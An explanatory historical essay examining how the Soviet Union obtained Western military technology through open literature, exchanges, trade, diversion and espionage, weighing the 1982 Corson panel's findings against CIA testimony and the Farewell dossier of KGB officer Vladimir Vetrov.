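# How the Soviet Union acquired Western technology: open publication, trade, diversion and espionage

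## How did the Soviet Union organise its search for Western technology?

During the Cold War the Soviet Union ran a state programme to obtain technology from the United States, Western Europe and Japan, chiefly for its armed forces. Soviet officials bought machinery, read published research and sent scientists abroad on exchanges. They also smuggled goods past Western export controls and ran spies. By the early 1980s Americans were arguing over which of these routes did the most damage. The answer mattered because no single countermeasure, such as counterintelligence or limits on publication, would work against every route.

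The CIA's secret report *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (February 1982) uses "technology" broadly. The term covers scientific knowledge, technical information, finished products and the machines that make and test them. It also includes know-how, the practical skill that people learn mainly by working beside someone who already has it.

The argument over Soviet acquisition of Western technology became urgent in 1981 and 1982. Détente, the easing of relations between Washington and Moscow in the 1970s, had increased trade and scientific contact, and Soviet delegations had toured American firms and laboratories from 1972. Gus Weiss writes in *The Farewell Dossier*, his account of these years as a White House official, that about a third of one 100-member agricultural delegation were known or suspected intelligence officers. Many in Washington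 also believed that the American lead in military technology was shrinking, and that the Soviets could not have narrowed it without Western help. In the summer of 1981, President Mitterrand of France told President Reagan about Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer who was passing documents on the collection effort to French intelligence.

American officials partly blamed open science for the loss of technology. Frank Carlucci, the deputy secretary of defense, complained in January 1982 that the Soviets exploited scientific exchanges to gather military information. In March Lawrence Brady, an assistant secretary of commerce, compared the KGB's network to "a gigantic vacuum cleaner" and counted academic freedom among the weaknesses it exploited. A National Academy of Sciences panel under the physicist Dale Corson examined the charge. Its report, *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982),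 concluded that scientific communication accounted for a very small part of the loss. The dispute continued after the panel had finished deliberating. Only days before an optics conference in San Diego, the Department of Defense warned speakers that their unclassified papers might break export rules or their contracts, and more than 150 of the 626 scheduled papers were withdrawn.

### From a designer's request to a yearly score

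*Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (Office of the Secretary of Defense, 1985), an unsigned white paper that the Pentagon released in September 1985, is the fullest public account of the Soviet ordering system. Robert Gates, then the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, sent out copies the same day. He told one recipient that he might find "the graphics and style familiar" (*Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*, 1985), which strongly suggests that the CIA produced the paper. The white paper argues for tighter controls, so its evaluative language warrants some caution, but it describes the paperwork in enough detail to follow step by step.

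The Military-Industrial Commission (VPK, from its Russian initials) was at the centre of the search. It brought together the ministers responsible for aircraft, missiles, warships, nuclear weapons, electronics and other military production. Foreign technology was only part of its work. It also reviewed proposals for new weapons and enforced military priorities throughout the economy, according to *Soviet Science and Weapons Acquisition* (Alexander, 1982), a RAND Corporation study for the Corson panel.

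Alexander also explains why designers might want foreign help. They worked in bureaus separate from the research institutes and the factories, and the planned economy responded slowly to new needs. They also had strong reasons to avoid untried technology, and a Western device that already worked carried much less risk. Soviet standards also gave designers a reason to look abroad. According to the white paper, officials compared every major project with the best Western technology before approving it, and designers had to repeat the comparison during development.

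Soviet ministries requested specific Western equipment. In the early 1980s, for example, the Ministry of the Electronics Industry asked for a Fairchild/Xincom memory tester, an American machine for checking semiconductor memory chips. The National Academies panel reported that tens of thousands of Soviet staff helped ministries find such technology by sifting and routing unclassified material from around the world, and design bureaus and institutes reviewed the open literature for advances worth requesting.

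The VPK turned approved requests into "requirements", its term for collection orders. The Director of Central Intelligence's *Potential for the Transfer of US Space Technology to the Soviet Union* (1984), a top-secret estimate, lists what an order usually contained: the item, its priority, how long the order was valid, the ministry that wanted the item, the most likely sources and a budget. Some orders also named people who had the item. The tester order asked for a sample and documents. Its priority code, B-I, meant that the item was expected to save substantial time and money in producing new weapons. The VPK set a spending limit of 4.5 million rubles and assigned the order to the Ministry of Foreign Trade and the KGB.

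That was a large sum for one order. The VPK set aside about half a billion rubles a year to buy single examples of Western hardware and documents, which the white paper converts to roughly $1.4 billion in 1980 purchasing power. At the same rate, the tester's ceiling was about $12.6 million, nearly one per cent of the annual fund. The ceiling evidently did not depend on an item's priority. Components for a cruise missile's computer memory were rated "most critical", higher than the tester, but had a ceiling of only 170,000 rubles.

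Orders for documents could be just as exact. In the mid-1970s the Ministry of the Radio Industry, which built mainframe computers, asked for technical documentation on three models of the IBM 370, operating-system data no older than 1974, and information on IBM's future projects. The order named IBM as the source and the KGB as the collector. Soviet and East European engineers modelled their Ryad computers on the IBM 360 and 370. The VPK issued between 3,000 and 5,000 new, amended or renewed orders each year, and collectors filled about a third of those outstanding.

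The VPK had several collectors to choose from, and it often gave the same order to more than one:

- **The KGB** worked through Directorate T, its department for scientific and technical intelligence, which dated from 1970. The white paper puts the directorate at about 1,000 officers. Nearly 300 of them served abroad in units called Line X, typically posing as science attachés or trade officials, and most had scientific training.
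- **The GRU**, Soviet military intelligence, had about 1,500 officers abroad. It kept no separate corps of science specialists, but most of its officers had technical backgrounds and all of them had scientific collection among their duties.
- **The East European services** worked to Soviet orders, often in return for economic concessions. Western firms tended to see a Pole or a Hungarian as less of a threat than a Russian, and some countries, the United States among them, restricted their travel less.
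- **The Ministry of Foreign Trade** gave cover to hundreds of intelligence officers and also collected on its own account, mostly in the open. It concentrated on equipment for making microelectronics and on communications products, which probably explains its place on the tester order.
- **The State Committee for Science and Technology**, or GKNT, arranged scientific agreements with Western governments and allocated scarce foreign currency for legal purchases. When open means failed, it passed the task to the intelligence services.
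- **The Academy of Sciences** sent its researchers to Western universities and conferences. A smaller body, the State Committee for Foreign Economic Relations, also collected in the open.

The Director of Central Intelligence noted that Soviet officials classed all of this as intelligence work, whoever did it and however they did it. A Western statement that "Soviet intelligence" acquired something therefore does not show whether it was secret. For example, the GRU, a secret service, obtained documents from a scientific meeting, an International Radar Conference, and Soviet evaluators rated them highly.

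Acquired material went to a clearing house. *Moscow's Technology Parasites* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1984), which drew on CIA testimony to Congress, calls it the Technical Center and places it inside the GKNT. The ministries then had to report how they had used their share. Engineers copied the tester's design concepts into a Soviet counterpart, saving several hundred man-years of development work, according to the white paper.

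Each year the VPK combined the ministries' evaluations into a report for the government and the Communist Party's Central Committee, with copies to the collectors' headquarters. The report gave the number of documents and samples obtained, the orders satisfied at each priority level and the rubles saved. These figures came from people with a stake in them. The white paper says that Soviet managers tended to inflate savings to enhance their own role, but it calls the totals conservative, in part because they probably left out capital costs. The count of items delivered seems more reliable than the estimate of their value, since it can be checked against the items themselves.

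The VPK's records also left out a good deal of what the Soviet Union took from the West, so percentages for the VPK programme do not describe the whole effort. A second programme, apparently administered separately, bought and smuggled production equipment in quantity for direct use in factories. Its main office was the Main Engineering and Technical Administration of the Ministry of Foreign Trade, which was staffed largely by intelligence officers and grew from about 12 people in 1970 to about 70 in 1983.

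### Five channels and the law between them

The simplest channel is open literature, meaning journals, technical reports and government documents that anyone can legally read or buy. The CIA reported that Soviet buyers had recently purchased tens of thousands of unclassified American documents on subjects including guided missiles and space vehicles.

Scientists on exchange visits can pick up know-how that is never published in journals. The Corson panel recorded that long visits with real participation in research were a leading concern of American intelligence. Officials often cited S. A. Gubin, a Soviet exchange scholar who took classes from a US Navy consultant on fuel-air munitions, weapons that ignite a cloud of fuel. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Soviet work on these weapons increased markedly after Gubin went home. The timing suggests a connection, but it does not establish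 what Gubin learned or whether the Soviet programme needed it.

In a legal sale, a Western company supplies equipment or a whole plant with its government's consent. During the 1970s, for example, an American firm sold the Soviet Union precision grinding machines for small bearings. According to the CIA, a few of these machines were enough to supply Soviet missile designers with all the high-quality bearings they needed, sooner than Soviet industry could have managed alone.

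Export controls limited legal sales. Western governments coordinated theirs through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee, an informal body that dated from 1949 or January 1950 (American documents give both). In the early 1980s its 15 members were the United States, Canada, Japan and twelve European members of NATO. They agreed on a list of goods and data that none of them would sell to the Soviet bloc without an exception. The list changed with policy. In 1974, for example, President Nixon allowed sales of somewhat more powerful computers and barred the export of the largest, according to Weiss. Neutral countries such as Sweden and Austria were outside the committee, and the Corson panel counted this limited membership as a Western weakness.

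Diversion is the illegal shipment of unclassified but export-controlled goods to a forbidden buyer or for a forbidden use. Richard Mueller, a West German trader, used front companies in South Africa and West Germany to buy American VAX computers, which the Soviets valued for designing microchips. Swedish and West German authorities seized part of the shipment on its way east in late 1983 and early 1984. A buyer can also break the terms of sale without reshipping the goods. In the mid-1970s the Soviets bought American riveting equipment with assurances that it was for civilian use, then installed it in a factory that made fighter aircraft.

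Espionage obtains information that its owner is trying to keep secret. William Bell, a radar specialist at Hughes Aircraft in California, worked for Polish intelligence from 1978 to 1981. According to the white paper, Bell's material saved the Soviets tens of millions of rubles and advanced their technology by about five years.

American officials called technology "controlled" if it was under any of several restrictions. The term is clearest when limited to technology that a Western government has classified, embargoed or put under export licence. The 1984 estimate also applied it to company secrets, which need a separate name because a firm may guard a process that no government has restricted.

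The Soviets combined channels to equip their microelectronics plants, buying what they legally could and getting the rest illegally, so a single production line might depend on several channels. Western rules also affected which channel they used. Under the VPK system, as the Director of Central Intelligence described it, an order became a target for illegal purchase or espionage when open sources, exchanges and legal purchases could not satisfy it. Weiss saw the same effect in the 1974 computer rules, which left Line X to seek by espionage what Soviet buyers could no longer obtain openly. When secret collection accounts for a large share of the most prized items, that share therefore partly reflects how much the West had restricted.

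### The four steps of a transfer

The Corson panel divided a technology transfer into four steps: an adversary tries to obtain something, it reaches the adversary's country, engineers there absorb it into their own technology, and military strength improves as a result. In 1982 the panel found extensive evidence of Soviet attempts and good documentation of some individual losses. Evidence on absorption was "fragmentary and conflicting", and evidence on military results was thinner still. To measure the damage from any one channel, analysts would have had to trace information from its American origin into a particular Soviet weapon, in enough cases to generalise.

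The VPK's paperwork, which the panel's report does not draw on, fills in some of this. Its orders record attempts, its delivery counts record transfers, and it includes the ministries' own claims about absorption. Military gain remained the hardest step to see, partly because acquired technology took years to reach weapons. The 1984 estimate put the usual lag at five to ten years, so much of what collectors delivered in the late 1970s had yet to appear in service. In the typical case of the memory tester, the white paper gives the order, confirms the delivery and reports a Soviet copy, but names no weapon that the copy improved.

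## What did the Corson panel find, and on what evidence?

The National Academies' Corson panel published its report on 30 September 1982, six months after Academy and Defense Department officials agreed on the study. It found that the Soviet Union had obtained a great deal of American technology with direct military uses, and that a significant part of this transfer had damaged national security. The panel wrote that scientific communication, including communication involving universities, had been "a very small part of this transfer up to the present time".

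The panel looked closely at cases in which the United States had lost technology critical to its security. According to the National Academies report, intelligence officials showed the panel "no documented examples that were the direct result of open scientific communication". This doesn't rule out undocumented losses or indirect ones, as could happen if a Soviet designer learned from a conference paper which device to request from the KGB.

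The panel had no doubt that the Soviets had obtained a substantial volume of information through open science, and that American basic research had strengthened Soviet science. It also reported that the Soviets did most of their scientific and technical collection by overt means. This is compatible with open science causing only a very small share of the damage, partly because overt collection covers much more than science. The panel listed 17 possible channels, and the 11 overt ones included legal equipment purchases, licences, joint ventures and the sale of whole factories. Volume is also a poor guide to value, since a page from a journal counts the same as a page from a radar manual.

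### Who briefed the panel

Most of the 19 members were university leaders, scientists or executives of technology firms, but several knew the classified side of the subject. William Perry had been the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Samuel Phillips had directed the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications. The Department of Defense helped pay for the study, and intelligence officials gave the whole panel three briefings at the secret level, according to the National Academies preface.

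Six members with the highest clearances, including Phillips, learned more at meetings with intelligence officials on 5 May and 21 June 1982, where the briefings drew on all sources. Deutch, Killian and colleagues (1982) reported in *Memorandum from the Intelligence Subpanel* "little evidence" that open scientific communication had been important in the total loss of military technology. Every militarily important loss that the agencies had specifically traced had occurred outside both the universities and free communication.

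Nearly everything the panel knew about actual losses, however, came from the agencies. On 29 March, before the panel's first session, Admiral Bobby Inman, the CIA's deputy director, told two House subcommittees that scientific papers were only a "very small part of the problem". Hilts reported the remark in the Washington Post article *Inman Repeats Warning on Soviets, U.S. Technology*. Six months later the panel stated the same conclusion in almost the same phrase. It also took two tables of Soviet acquisitions from a CIA paper issued in April. The Corson report's agreement with the CIA therefore adds little to the CIA's own findings.

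The finding does carry some weight, because the agencies had reason to show the panel any evidence of damage they had. Inman wanted scientists to let the government review some of their papers, and the Pentagon wanted tighter limits on exchanges. Draft terms of reference for the study, which the CIA's *NAS Study* (1982) reproduces, stated that officials had evidence that access to unclassified research had notably strengthened the Soviet military. Officials could have presented such evidence in the secret briefings, but the panel came away with reports of misbehaving visitors and no specific evidence of damage.

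### Inman's 70 per cent

The panel took its one overall estimate from Inman (1982). In *Statement of Admiral B.R. Inman*, given to a Senate subcommittee on 11 May, he said that Soviet and East European intelligence services had made about 70 per cent of Soviet acquisitions of militarily useful Western technology. The services used "clandestine, technical, and overt collection operations", and the sources he listed ranged from classified reports and company secrets to open technical documents. He did not divide the 70 per cent between open and secret methods or explain how it was calculated.

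Hilts's account of the March hearing describes the same 70 per cent as the share that came from Soviet "espionage activities". Whether Inman or Hilts chose the word "espionage", it turned an estimate of who collected the technology into one of how they collected it.

Inman testified in May that most of the other 20 to 30 per cent came through legal purchases, open publications and other Soviet organisations such as the trade ministry. Only a small percentage came from "the direct technical exchanges conducted by scientists and students". The National Academies panel cited this testimony for a broader category, "communications involving scientists and students". But Inman had counted open publications among the larger sources, so his May figures support a small share only for visits and exchanges. His March testimony is better evidence of a small share for scientific papers, because it attributed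 only a small percentage of the other 30 per cent to scientists' failure to keep sensitive work secret. However, that estimate leaves out any papers that intelligence officers collected.

The CIA's own assessments changed in a similar way during the spring. Its secret report of February 1982 credited the "overwhelming share" of militarily significant acquisitions to two methods, clandestine acquisition and illegal trade. Its unclassified April paper repeats much of the February text but credits the "overwhelming majority" to organizations, namely the Soviet intelligence services and their East European partners, according to the reprint in the Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982). A declassified manual that a GRU officer bought over the counter would therefore count towards the April majority but not the February share. Neither version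 gives a percentage.

The CIA did not dismiss open sources either. It wrote that legal and illegal acquisitions together often gave the Soviets a complete capability that neither would have given alone. The April paper adds that unclassified documents, some of them formerly secret, became significant once the Soviets collected them on a massive scale and processed them centrally. Inman said public material also helped the Soviets "better target their espionage activities". This makes any percentage breakdown harder to interpret, because it credits espionage with acquisitions that open reading made possible.

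The subpanel was less impressed. Deutch and colleagues estimated that perhaps 100,000 people in the Soviet Union sifted open material, and they doubted that digesting so much literature was an effective way to speed up technology transfer. They had seen no meaningful intelligence on how well the material reached military users, so their judgment was an informed guess. The CIA had little more evidence for its confidence that Soviet weapons designers would benefit from the documents.

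### Screening exchange visitors

American agencies knew far more about foreign visitors than about foreign readers. Since the mid-1950s an interagency committee, COMEX, had advised the State Department on proposed visits by scientists and students from Communist countries. When federal money was involved, officials saw the research plan well before the visitor was due. They turned down some programmes and altered many more to keep visitors away from sensitive work.

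Deutch and colleagues reported that COMEX formally reviewed only about 7 per cent of the programmes it screened, because it expected no significant problems from the rest. About a third of those it reviewed posed significant technology transfer problems, and perhaps half raised "some" concerns. On these figures, roughly two of every hundred screened programmes posed a significant problem, and another three or four raised lesser concerns.

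Exchanges of graduate students and young faculty looked much worse. The International Research and Exchanges Board ran the main programme, and the CIA reported that in each of the previous two years reviewers had found more than a third of its 50 proposals completely unacceptable. These candidates came to study and do research at American universities, which may explain much of the gap between their rejection rate and the COMEX average. The rejections reflect reviewers' fears about the proposed topics and are not evidence that the Soviet Union acquired any technology.

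Once visiting scholars had arrived, the government relied heavily on their hosts to limit what they did. In September 1981, the State Department asked a computer science professor at the University of Minnesota to have the university restrict a visiting scholar's activities. The correspondence is among the National Academies working papers. Privately sponsored exchanges were growing, and the government had little leverage over them.

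Officials reported abuses of varying seriousness. Some visitors strayed beyond their agreed field of study. Others could not account for their time, or spent much of it in libraries on unrelated subjects. Some tried to evade limits on their travel. In one or two incidents, a visitor did something clearly illegal. The subpanel included intelligence "drops" and attempts to examine secure containers in this category.

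The subpanel called these episodes disturbing but found no evidence of significant consequences. It also questioned some of the agencies' criteria. Some intelligence officers treated heavy library use, or less than total dedication to a project, as suspicious. The subpanel remarked that this standard would make most American researchers suspects on their own campuses.

The subpanel gave the screening as one reason why losses through personal contact had been limited, so the record cannot show how much would have been lost without it. Most published papers were not screened in this way.

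### The cases officials cited

Carlucci had made a detailed case against the exchanges before the panel existed, in a January letter to the journal *Science* that is reproduced in the CIA's *Scientific Exchanges and U.S. National Security* (1982). The letter's best-known example is Gubin, the exchange scholar who studied fuel-air explosives. Carlucci wrote that Gubin also ordered numerous openly available documents on the subject from the government's technical information service during his stay, then returned home to work on such weapons.

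In another case, a Soviet visitor named Rozhdestvensky had been gone for months before officials learned that his research paper concerned a craft that flies just above the surface on the air trapped beneath its wings. The Soviets had been trying to build such craft for years, so the visit may be better evidence of what interested them than of what they gained. Carlucci also described an exchange on the deformation and fracture of metals. An American government scientist blocked it as militarily sensitive and later found that the Soviets had obtained the information through a new exchange on corrosion.

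The case of Gyorgy Zimmer, a Hungarian physicist, comes closest to contradicting the panel. According to Carlucci, Zimmer gave the Soviets scientific knowledge about magnetic bubble memories, a form of computer storage, that he had gained on frequent visits to American laboratories. The discovery led the US government to keep Soviet-bloc scientists out of two conferences in early 1980. If Carlucci was right, a transfer did take place through scientific contact, but he did not name a weapon that benefited, and the panel found no benefit to an identifiable Soviet military system in the visitor episodes it examined.

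A critic quoted in the New York Times' *Curbs Being Urged on Data to Soviet* (1982) objected that Carlucci had relied mainly on half a dozen bad cases. Nearly all of them involved people who travelled. Carlucci complained that the exchange of publications was one-sided, because Americans explained the purpose of their papers and published them without censorship, and the US government sold its research reports cheaply to anyone, while the Soviets withheld theirs. Apart from Gubin's document orders, he gave no example of a publication helping a Soviet weapons programme.

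Brady's evidence had even less to do with science. In his March speech he cited two prosecutions in California. One of them, which Hilts described, was a case of diversion in which a company had shipped water-cooled copper mirrors for high-power lasers to the Soviet Union through West Germany.

### What can a missing case prove?

The National Academies panel conceded that its negative finding was "open to varying interpretations" because the evidence was incomplete and anecdotal. A negative finding is informative only if the search would probably have found something had it been there.

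Suppose, for illustration, that the Soviets had made ten serious gains from published American research. If analysts had a 50 per cent chance of detecting each one, the probability of their missing all ten would be about one in a thousand. If the chance were only 5 per cent, they would miss all ten about 60 per cent of the time. Nobody in 1982 knew the real detection rate, but for publications it was probably low.

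One reason is that intelligence work had not focused specifically on open communication, except for visitors from Communist countries, as Deutch and colleagues acknowledged. The agencies had given priority to the channels they considered larger. This was a sensible use of limited staff, but it was bound to produce more evidence about those channels. The interagency committee responsible for technology transfer had received its mission only in late 1981 and had not yet organised its reports to show how much American scientific sources, or most other sources, had contributed.

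Papers are also much harder to trace than machines. A smuggled computer has a serial number, shipping documents and perhaps a dealer police can arrest. A Soviet engineer who reads an American journal in a Moscow library leaves no trace in the United States, and may combine what he reads with many other ideas before it affects a design. The subpanel compared searching for losses through open science to looking for a needle in a haystack.

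The lack of documented cases is much stronger evidence that little was lost through visitors than that little was lost through publications. American agencies had watched visitors for a quarter of a century and often had their names, dates and study plans, yet they still could not identify a military result.

### Published results and know-how

The panel based its conclusion about publications on both the lack of cases and the kind of knowledge that weapons builders use. In its National Academies report, the panel argued that published basic results rarely have direct military application. To use them, a manufacturer needs the "recipe", the series of practical steps that turns a scientific principle into a product. A long stay in a university research team or an industrial training agreement can convey this know-how effectively, but a paper or a brief conversation seldom does.

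The panel also doubted that new science would reach Soviet weapons quickly from any source. Soviet designers were cautious, as Alexander had found, and secrecy separated them from the researchers best able to understand foreign work. Basic research might take 10 to 20 years to apply, and the Soviets could often get the same science from other countries. The panel therefore concluded that, compared with other channels, open scientific communication posed no "material danger" in the near term.

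Officials who wanted tighter controls accepted much of this reasoning. In his letter to *Science*, Carlucci called Soviet basic research excellent on the whole and said the Soviet weakness was in "putting technology into production". The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute in Washington, argued that the volume of American literature created problems for Soviet readers, and that first-hand information from exchanges was particularly important to them. Both sides therefore agreed that a Soviet visitor could gain more useful knowledge in a laboratory than from journals. They disagreed about how many visitors had done so and how far to restrict the rest.

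The panel recommended leaving university research entirely open unless the work met four conditions: the field was moving quickly towards application, it had direct military or production uses, its transfer would give the Soviets a significant near-term advantage, and they could not get it from a less guarded source. Parts of microelectronics were the main example. Even there, the panel proposed barring citizens of designated countries from particular government-funded projects but not from classes or buildings. It explained that the danger came from a suspect visitor's long involvement in a research programme, not from a casual look at equipment or data.

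Papers and know-how are less distinct than this suggests. For the same sensitive projects, the panel proposed giving the funding agency 60 days to comment on a manuscript, but no power to veto it. That precaution makes sense only if a paper can sometimes convey part of the know-how.

The panel also observed that the most important fact about a technology is probably that it exists. Once the United States had used the atomic bomb, trained scientists elsewhere could make informed guesses about its nature, and governments knew that the effort could succeed. News of a success is public and helps rivals, but an analyst looking for lost documents and equipment would not count it.

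### Would universities become a bigger target?

Inman accepted that science accounted for a small share of past losses, but he still wanted scientists to submit some papers for review. He expected the Soviets to turn to other sources as the government stopped more of their espionage, and Science News' *Hearing considers impact of secrecy proposals on science* (1982) reported his warning that universities might become a greater target. He told the House subcommittees that if scientists did not voluntarily censor some sensitive papers, the government might impose restrictions within 6 to 18 months.

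The agencies believed that the shift had already begun. They reported that Soviet-bloc intelligence services had put more effort since the late 1970s into acquiring new technologies from universities and research centres. They also believed that American universities were doing more research on manufacturing processes, where know-how matters most.

The National Academies panel saw a "distinct possibility" that campuses would become much more attractive targets, and it called for a new assessment if conditions changed. It declined to forecast how large the universities' share of the losses might become. The Soviets were unlikely to run short of other channels soon, because these were numerous and poorly guarded.

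A larger share would not necessarily have meant a larger loss, either. Suppose that Soviet-bloc intelligence services obtained 70 of every 100 useful items, as Inman estimated, and that Western governments then halved that number to 35. The 30 items from universities, publications and legal trade would then make up 46 per cent of the total instead of 30 per cent, even though their number had not changed.

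## What did the Farewell documents show, and do later archives agree?

American analysts in 1982 worked largely from evidence they could see in the West, such as smuggled shipments, visitors' study plans and arrested spies. Vladimir Vetrov, the KGB officer whom French intelligence called Farewell, supplied records from the Soviet side. Vetrov had trained as an engineer and sought out technology in Paris from 1965 to 1970. He then returned to Moscow and joined Directorate T, where evaluating the material that Line X officers sent home gave him an overview that few officers abroad could have had.

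Oleson (2024), in *Farewell Dossier*, traces the case to 1970, when Vetrov, drunk, drove into a light pole in Paris and Jacques Prévost of the French electronics firm Thomson-CSF helped him hide the accident from Soviet officials. Prévost also had ties to the DST, France's domestic counterintelligence service. Ten years later Vetrov contacted him and offered to spy for the DST rather than France's foreign intelligence service, which he believed the KGB had penetrated. From the spring of 1981 he handed over material by swapping shopping baskets with a French military attaché's wife in a Moscow market. He never asked for money, so he had no obvious financial reason to invent material.

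Weiss's *Duping the Soviets: The Farewell Dossier* reports that President Mitterrand told President Reagan about Vetrov in July 1981, and that the French material then went to the CIA through Vice President Bush. *How the Secrets Moved East* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1997) reports that the CIA kept the material in its library under the code name "Kudo" and that only a handful of officials could read it. Weiss, then on the National Security Council staff, read the papers in October and November 1981.

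The supply of documents ended when Vetrov stabbed a man to death in Moscow and wounded his mistress. Weiss places the attack at about the time he met the CIA's director in January 1982, which would mean Vetrov spied for less than a year. Air & Space Forces Magazine dates it to November 1982, or about eighteen months after he began spying. A Soviet court convicted Vetrov of murder. The KGB discovered his spying only later, and executed him in 1983.

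### What the papers contained

Weiss counts 4,000 documents, but Oleson describes the dossier as about 4,000 pages. The difference could be large, since one report might run to dozens of pages. The papers included a list of the Soviet organisations that collected technology and Directorate T's summaries of its goals, achievements and unmet objectives. Vetrov also named more than 200 Line X officers at ten KGB stations in the West and provided more than 100 leads for identifying people those officers had recruited. If the Pentagon's later figure of nearly 300 Line X officers abroad is right, he exposed at least two-thirds of them.

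A second Academy panel, which studied export controls, confirmed in the National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem* (1987) that the Pentagon's 1985 white paper drew on the Farewell papers. The white paper's figures for the 1976–80 five-year plan are consistent with that source, because Vetrov began supplying documents just after the plan ended.

The white paper's figures for later years are harder to trace. Vetrov had lost his access by the end of 1982, so either other sources supplied the later results or the white paper relied on data from one or two early years. At least one figure was a forecast that more than 5,000 orders would be fully satisfied during the 1981–85 plan. The Academy panel attributed this forecast to the VPK itself.

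The orders also showed where the Soviet Union was weak, since ministries asked for what they could not make. Oleson reports that the Farewell documents indicated Soviet computing was much further behind the West than the CIA had thought possible.

### Line X inside the delegations

Before Farewell, the few American officials who suspected an organised collection programme had only anecdotes. Weiss recalls that intelligence managers turned down their requests for an investigation with replies such as "no evidence" and "not usual Soviet practice".

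In one anecdote, a delegation of leading scientists and managers from the Soviet computer and electronics industry obtained visas to visit the Uranus Liquid Crystal Watch Company in Mineola, Long Island. Three days before they arrived, they asked to add nearly every American computer and semiconductor firm to the itinerary. According to Weiss, they timed the request to leave the Defense Department no chance to object. The manoeuvre was legal, and Line X had found it by studying American regulations.

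Other visits mixed legal access with covert collection. At Boeing, a Soviet guest put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples. In 1973 Soviet negotiators offered to buy 50 Lockheed transport aircraft if the company, which was short of money, would build and equip a modern "aircraft city" in the Soviet Union. They made Boeing a similar offer. Weiss believed the Soviets were playing the two firms against each other to extract technical data from their bids.

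The computer tour would count as both KGB collection and an official exchange, because the visitors entered legally and their hosts showed them around. Weiss does not report what the visitors learned.

Former Soviet citizens describe a similar mixture. Alexei Brudno, a mathematician and software specialist, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that scientists usually had to agree to help the KGB before they were allowed to travel, and that KGB experts questioned them when they returned. He also said that Western scientists often gave Soviet colleagues papers that they would not have shared with competitors in NATO countries. If he is right, the Soviet Union learned more through scientific contact than the Corson panel could document, although he did not connect any of these papers to a weapon.

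Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB officer in Tokyo in the late 1970s, recalled that the 25 Line X officers there sent Moscow a ton of samples and documents every two weeks. He also described paying an engineer perhaps $100,000 for something that had cost $5 million.

### How far can the papers be trusted?

Western governments could use the names Vetrov supplied to test him. France expelled 47 Soviet officials in 1983, and Weiss estimated that about 200 Soviet intelligence officers and sources were expelled or compromised across Europe. The KGB would hardly have sacrificed so much of its network to make a false dossier convincing. Mitterrand later suspected that Vetrov had been a CIA plant, sent to see whether France would share the material, but Weiss thought this was mistaken.

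Authentic papers can still contain exaggerated claims. The National Academies panel warned that KGB authors may have inflated their successes in reports to their superiors. Defectors told Air & Space Forces Magazine that Line X officials often boasted of covering their own costs, and that in some years what they stole was worth more than the entire KGB budget. A department that justified itself this way had a strong incentive to put a high value on what it stole.

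This problem affected the VPK's yearly reports less, because the ministries rated the material rather than the collectors, though the ministries also had reasons to exaggerate. The ratings record what Soviet officials thought an item was worth. An American engineer might have rated the same manual as harmless, or as more damaging than the Soviets realised.

American deception may also have distorted the later results. In January 1982 Weiss proposed supplying Line X with altered versions of items on its wish list, designed to pass inspection and fail later. He writes that contrived computer chips reached Soviet military equipment and that flawed plans disrupted chemical plants. The Soviets could have counted such a chip as a satisfied order until it failed. Oleson also credits the operation with sabotaging a Soviet gas pipeline, but this claim remains disputed.

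Weiss read the papers as proof that Soviet military and civilian research depended "in large measure" on Western research. He had argued for years that the Soviets had a programme to acquire Western technology, and the papers showed he was right. They are weaker evidence for his claim of dependence, because a list of what the Soviets acquired does not show how much research they did themselves.

### Three rates of success

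Published accounts disagree about how often the collectors filled their orders:

| Account | Reported rate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Weiss | Two-thirds to three-fourths | Line X's orders; no period given |
| Office of the Secretary of Defense | About one-third a year | All VPK orders, wholly or partly filled |
| National Academies | 50 per cent | VPK orders fully satisfied in 1976–80 |

The annual rate of one-third and Weiss's two-thirds to three-fourths may describe much the same performance, because orders stayed open for more than a year and the VPK renewed many of them. Suppose that it issued 100 orders together and that collectors filled a third of those still open each year. They would have filled 33 after one year, about 56 after two and about 70 after three, which is within Weiss's range. In practice the total probably rose more slowly, because collectors would have filled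 the easiest orders first. The rates may also differ because the KGB did better than the other collectors.

The Academy panel's figure of 50 per cent for fully satisfied orders depends on how it counted renewals. The panel reported more than 3,500 such orders, which implies a total of about 7,000 over the five years. The Office of the Secretary of Defense gives more than 3,500 orders a year for the early 1980s and says that the number grew by about 15 per cent annually. If there were 3,500 orders in 1981 and earlier growth was at that rate, the five yearly lists for 1976–80 would have held about 11,700 entries. The 3,500 satisfied orders would then be 30 per cent of the total, close to the white paper's one-third. The 50 per cent figure makes sense if the panel counted each order only once, however many times the VPK renewed it.

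The choice of rate affected the policy lesson readers drew. Weiss called his figure "an impressive performance". The white paper took the many unfilled orders as a strong sign that Western security and export controls were having some effect. None of the three rates separates open from secret collection.

### Had Farewell already shaped the 1982 briefings?

The papers reached Washington months before the Corson panel began work, so officials could have used them to brief it. The CIA's secret report of 23 February 1982 already outlined the VPK system and said that Soviet aircraft designers could apparently "order" documents on Western aircraft and receive them within a few months. This account closely matches the system described in Vetrov's papers, but the report names no source for it, and the CIA could have learned the outline from earlier defectors and agents.

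Inman's estimate of about 70 per cent for the Soviet and East European intelligence services is another clue. The VPK's records, which the Pentagon published three years later, credited the same services with 60 to 70 per cent of fully satisfied orders. Inman may have taken his figure from the Farewell documents, or he may have reached it independently.

There are also reasons to think the panel did not see the papers themselves. The papers were classified well above secret, the level at which officials briefed the full panel. Even the six members who received fuller briefings had seen no meaningful intelligence on how well open material reached Soviet military users. They would probably have written something different if they had read the VPK's yearly reports.

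The public record does not settle the matter. It seems most likely that officials passed on some of Farewell's conclusions without showing the panel the documents or naming the source. That would fit the white paper's promise of "much more detail than could be revealed previously". If Inman relied on Farewell, the 1985 statistics do not independently confirm what he told Congress in 1982, because both came from the same Soviet files.

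### How French officials and others read the papers

In December 1983, before the United States released the VPK's figures, the French journal *Défense Nationale* published an article outlining the Soviet system for scientific and technical intelligence. It appeared under the name Henri Regnard, a pseudonym for a senior French counterintelligence official, and named the same leading bodies that the white paper later described. The French journalist Thierry Wolton later reported that Regnard was the officer handling Farewell and had worked from Farewell's documents. If so, the article does not independently corroborate them.

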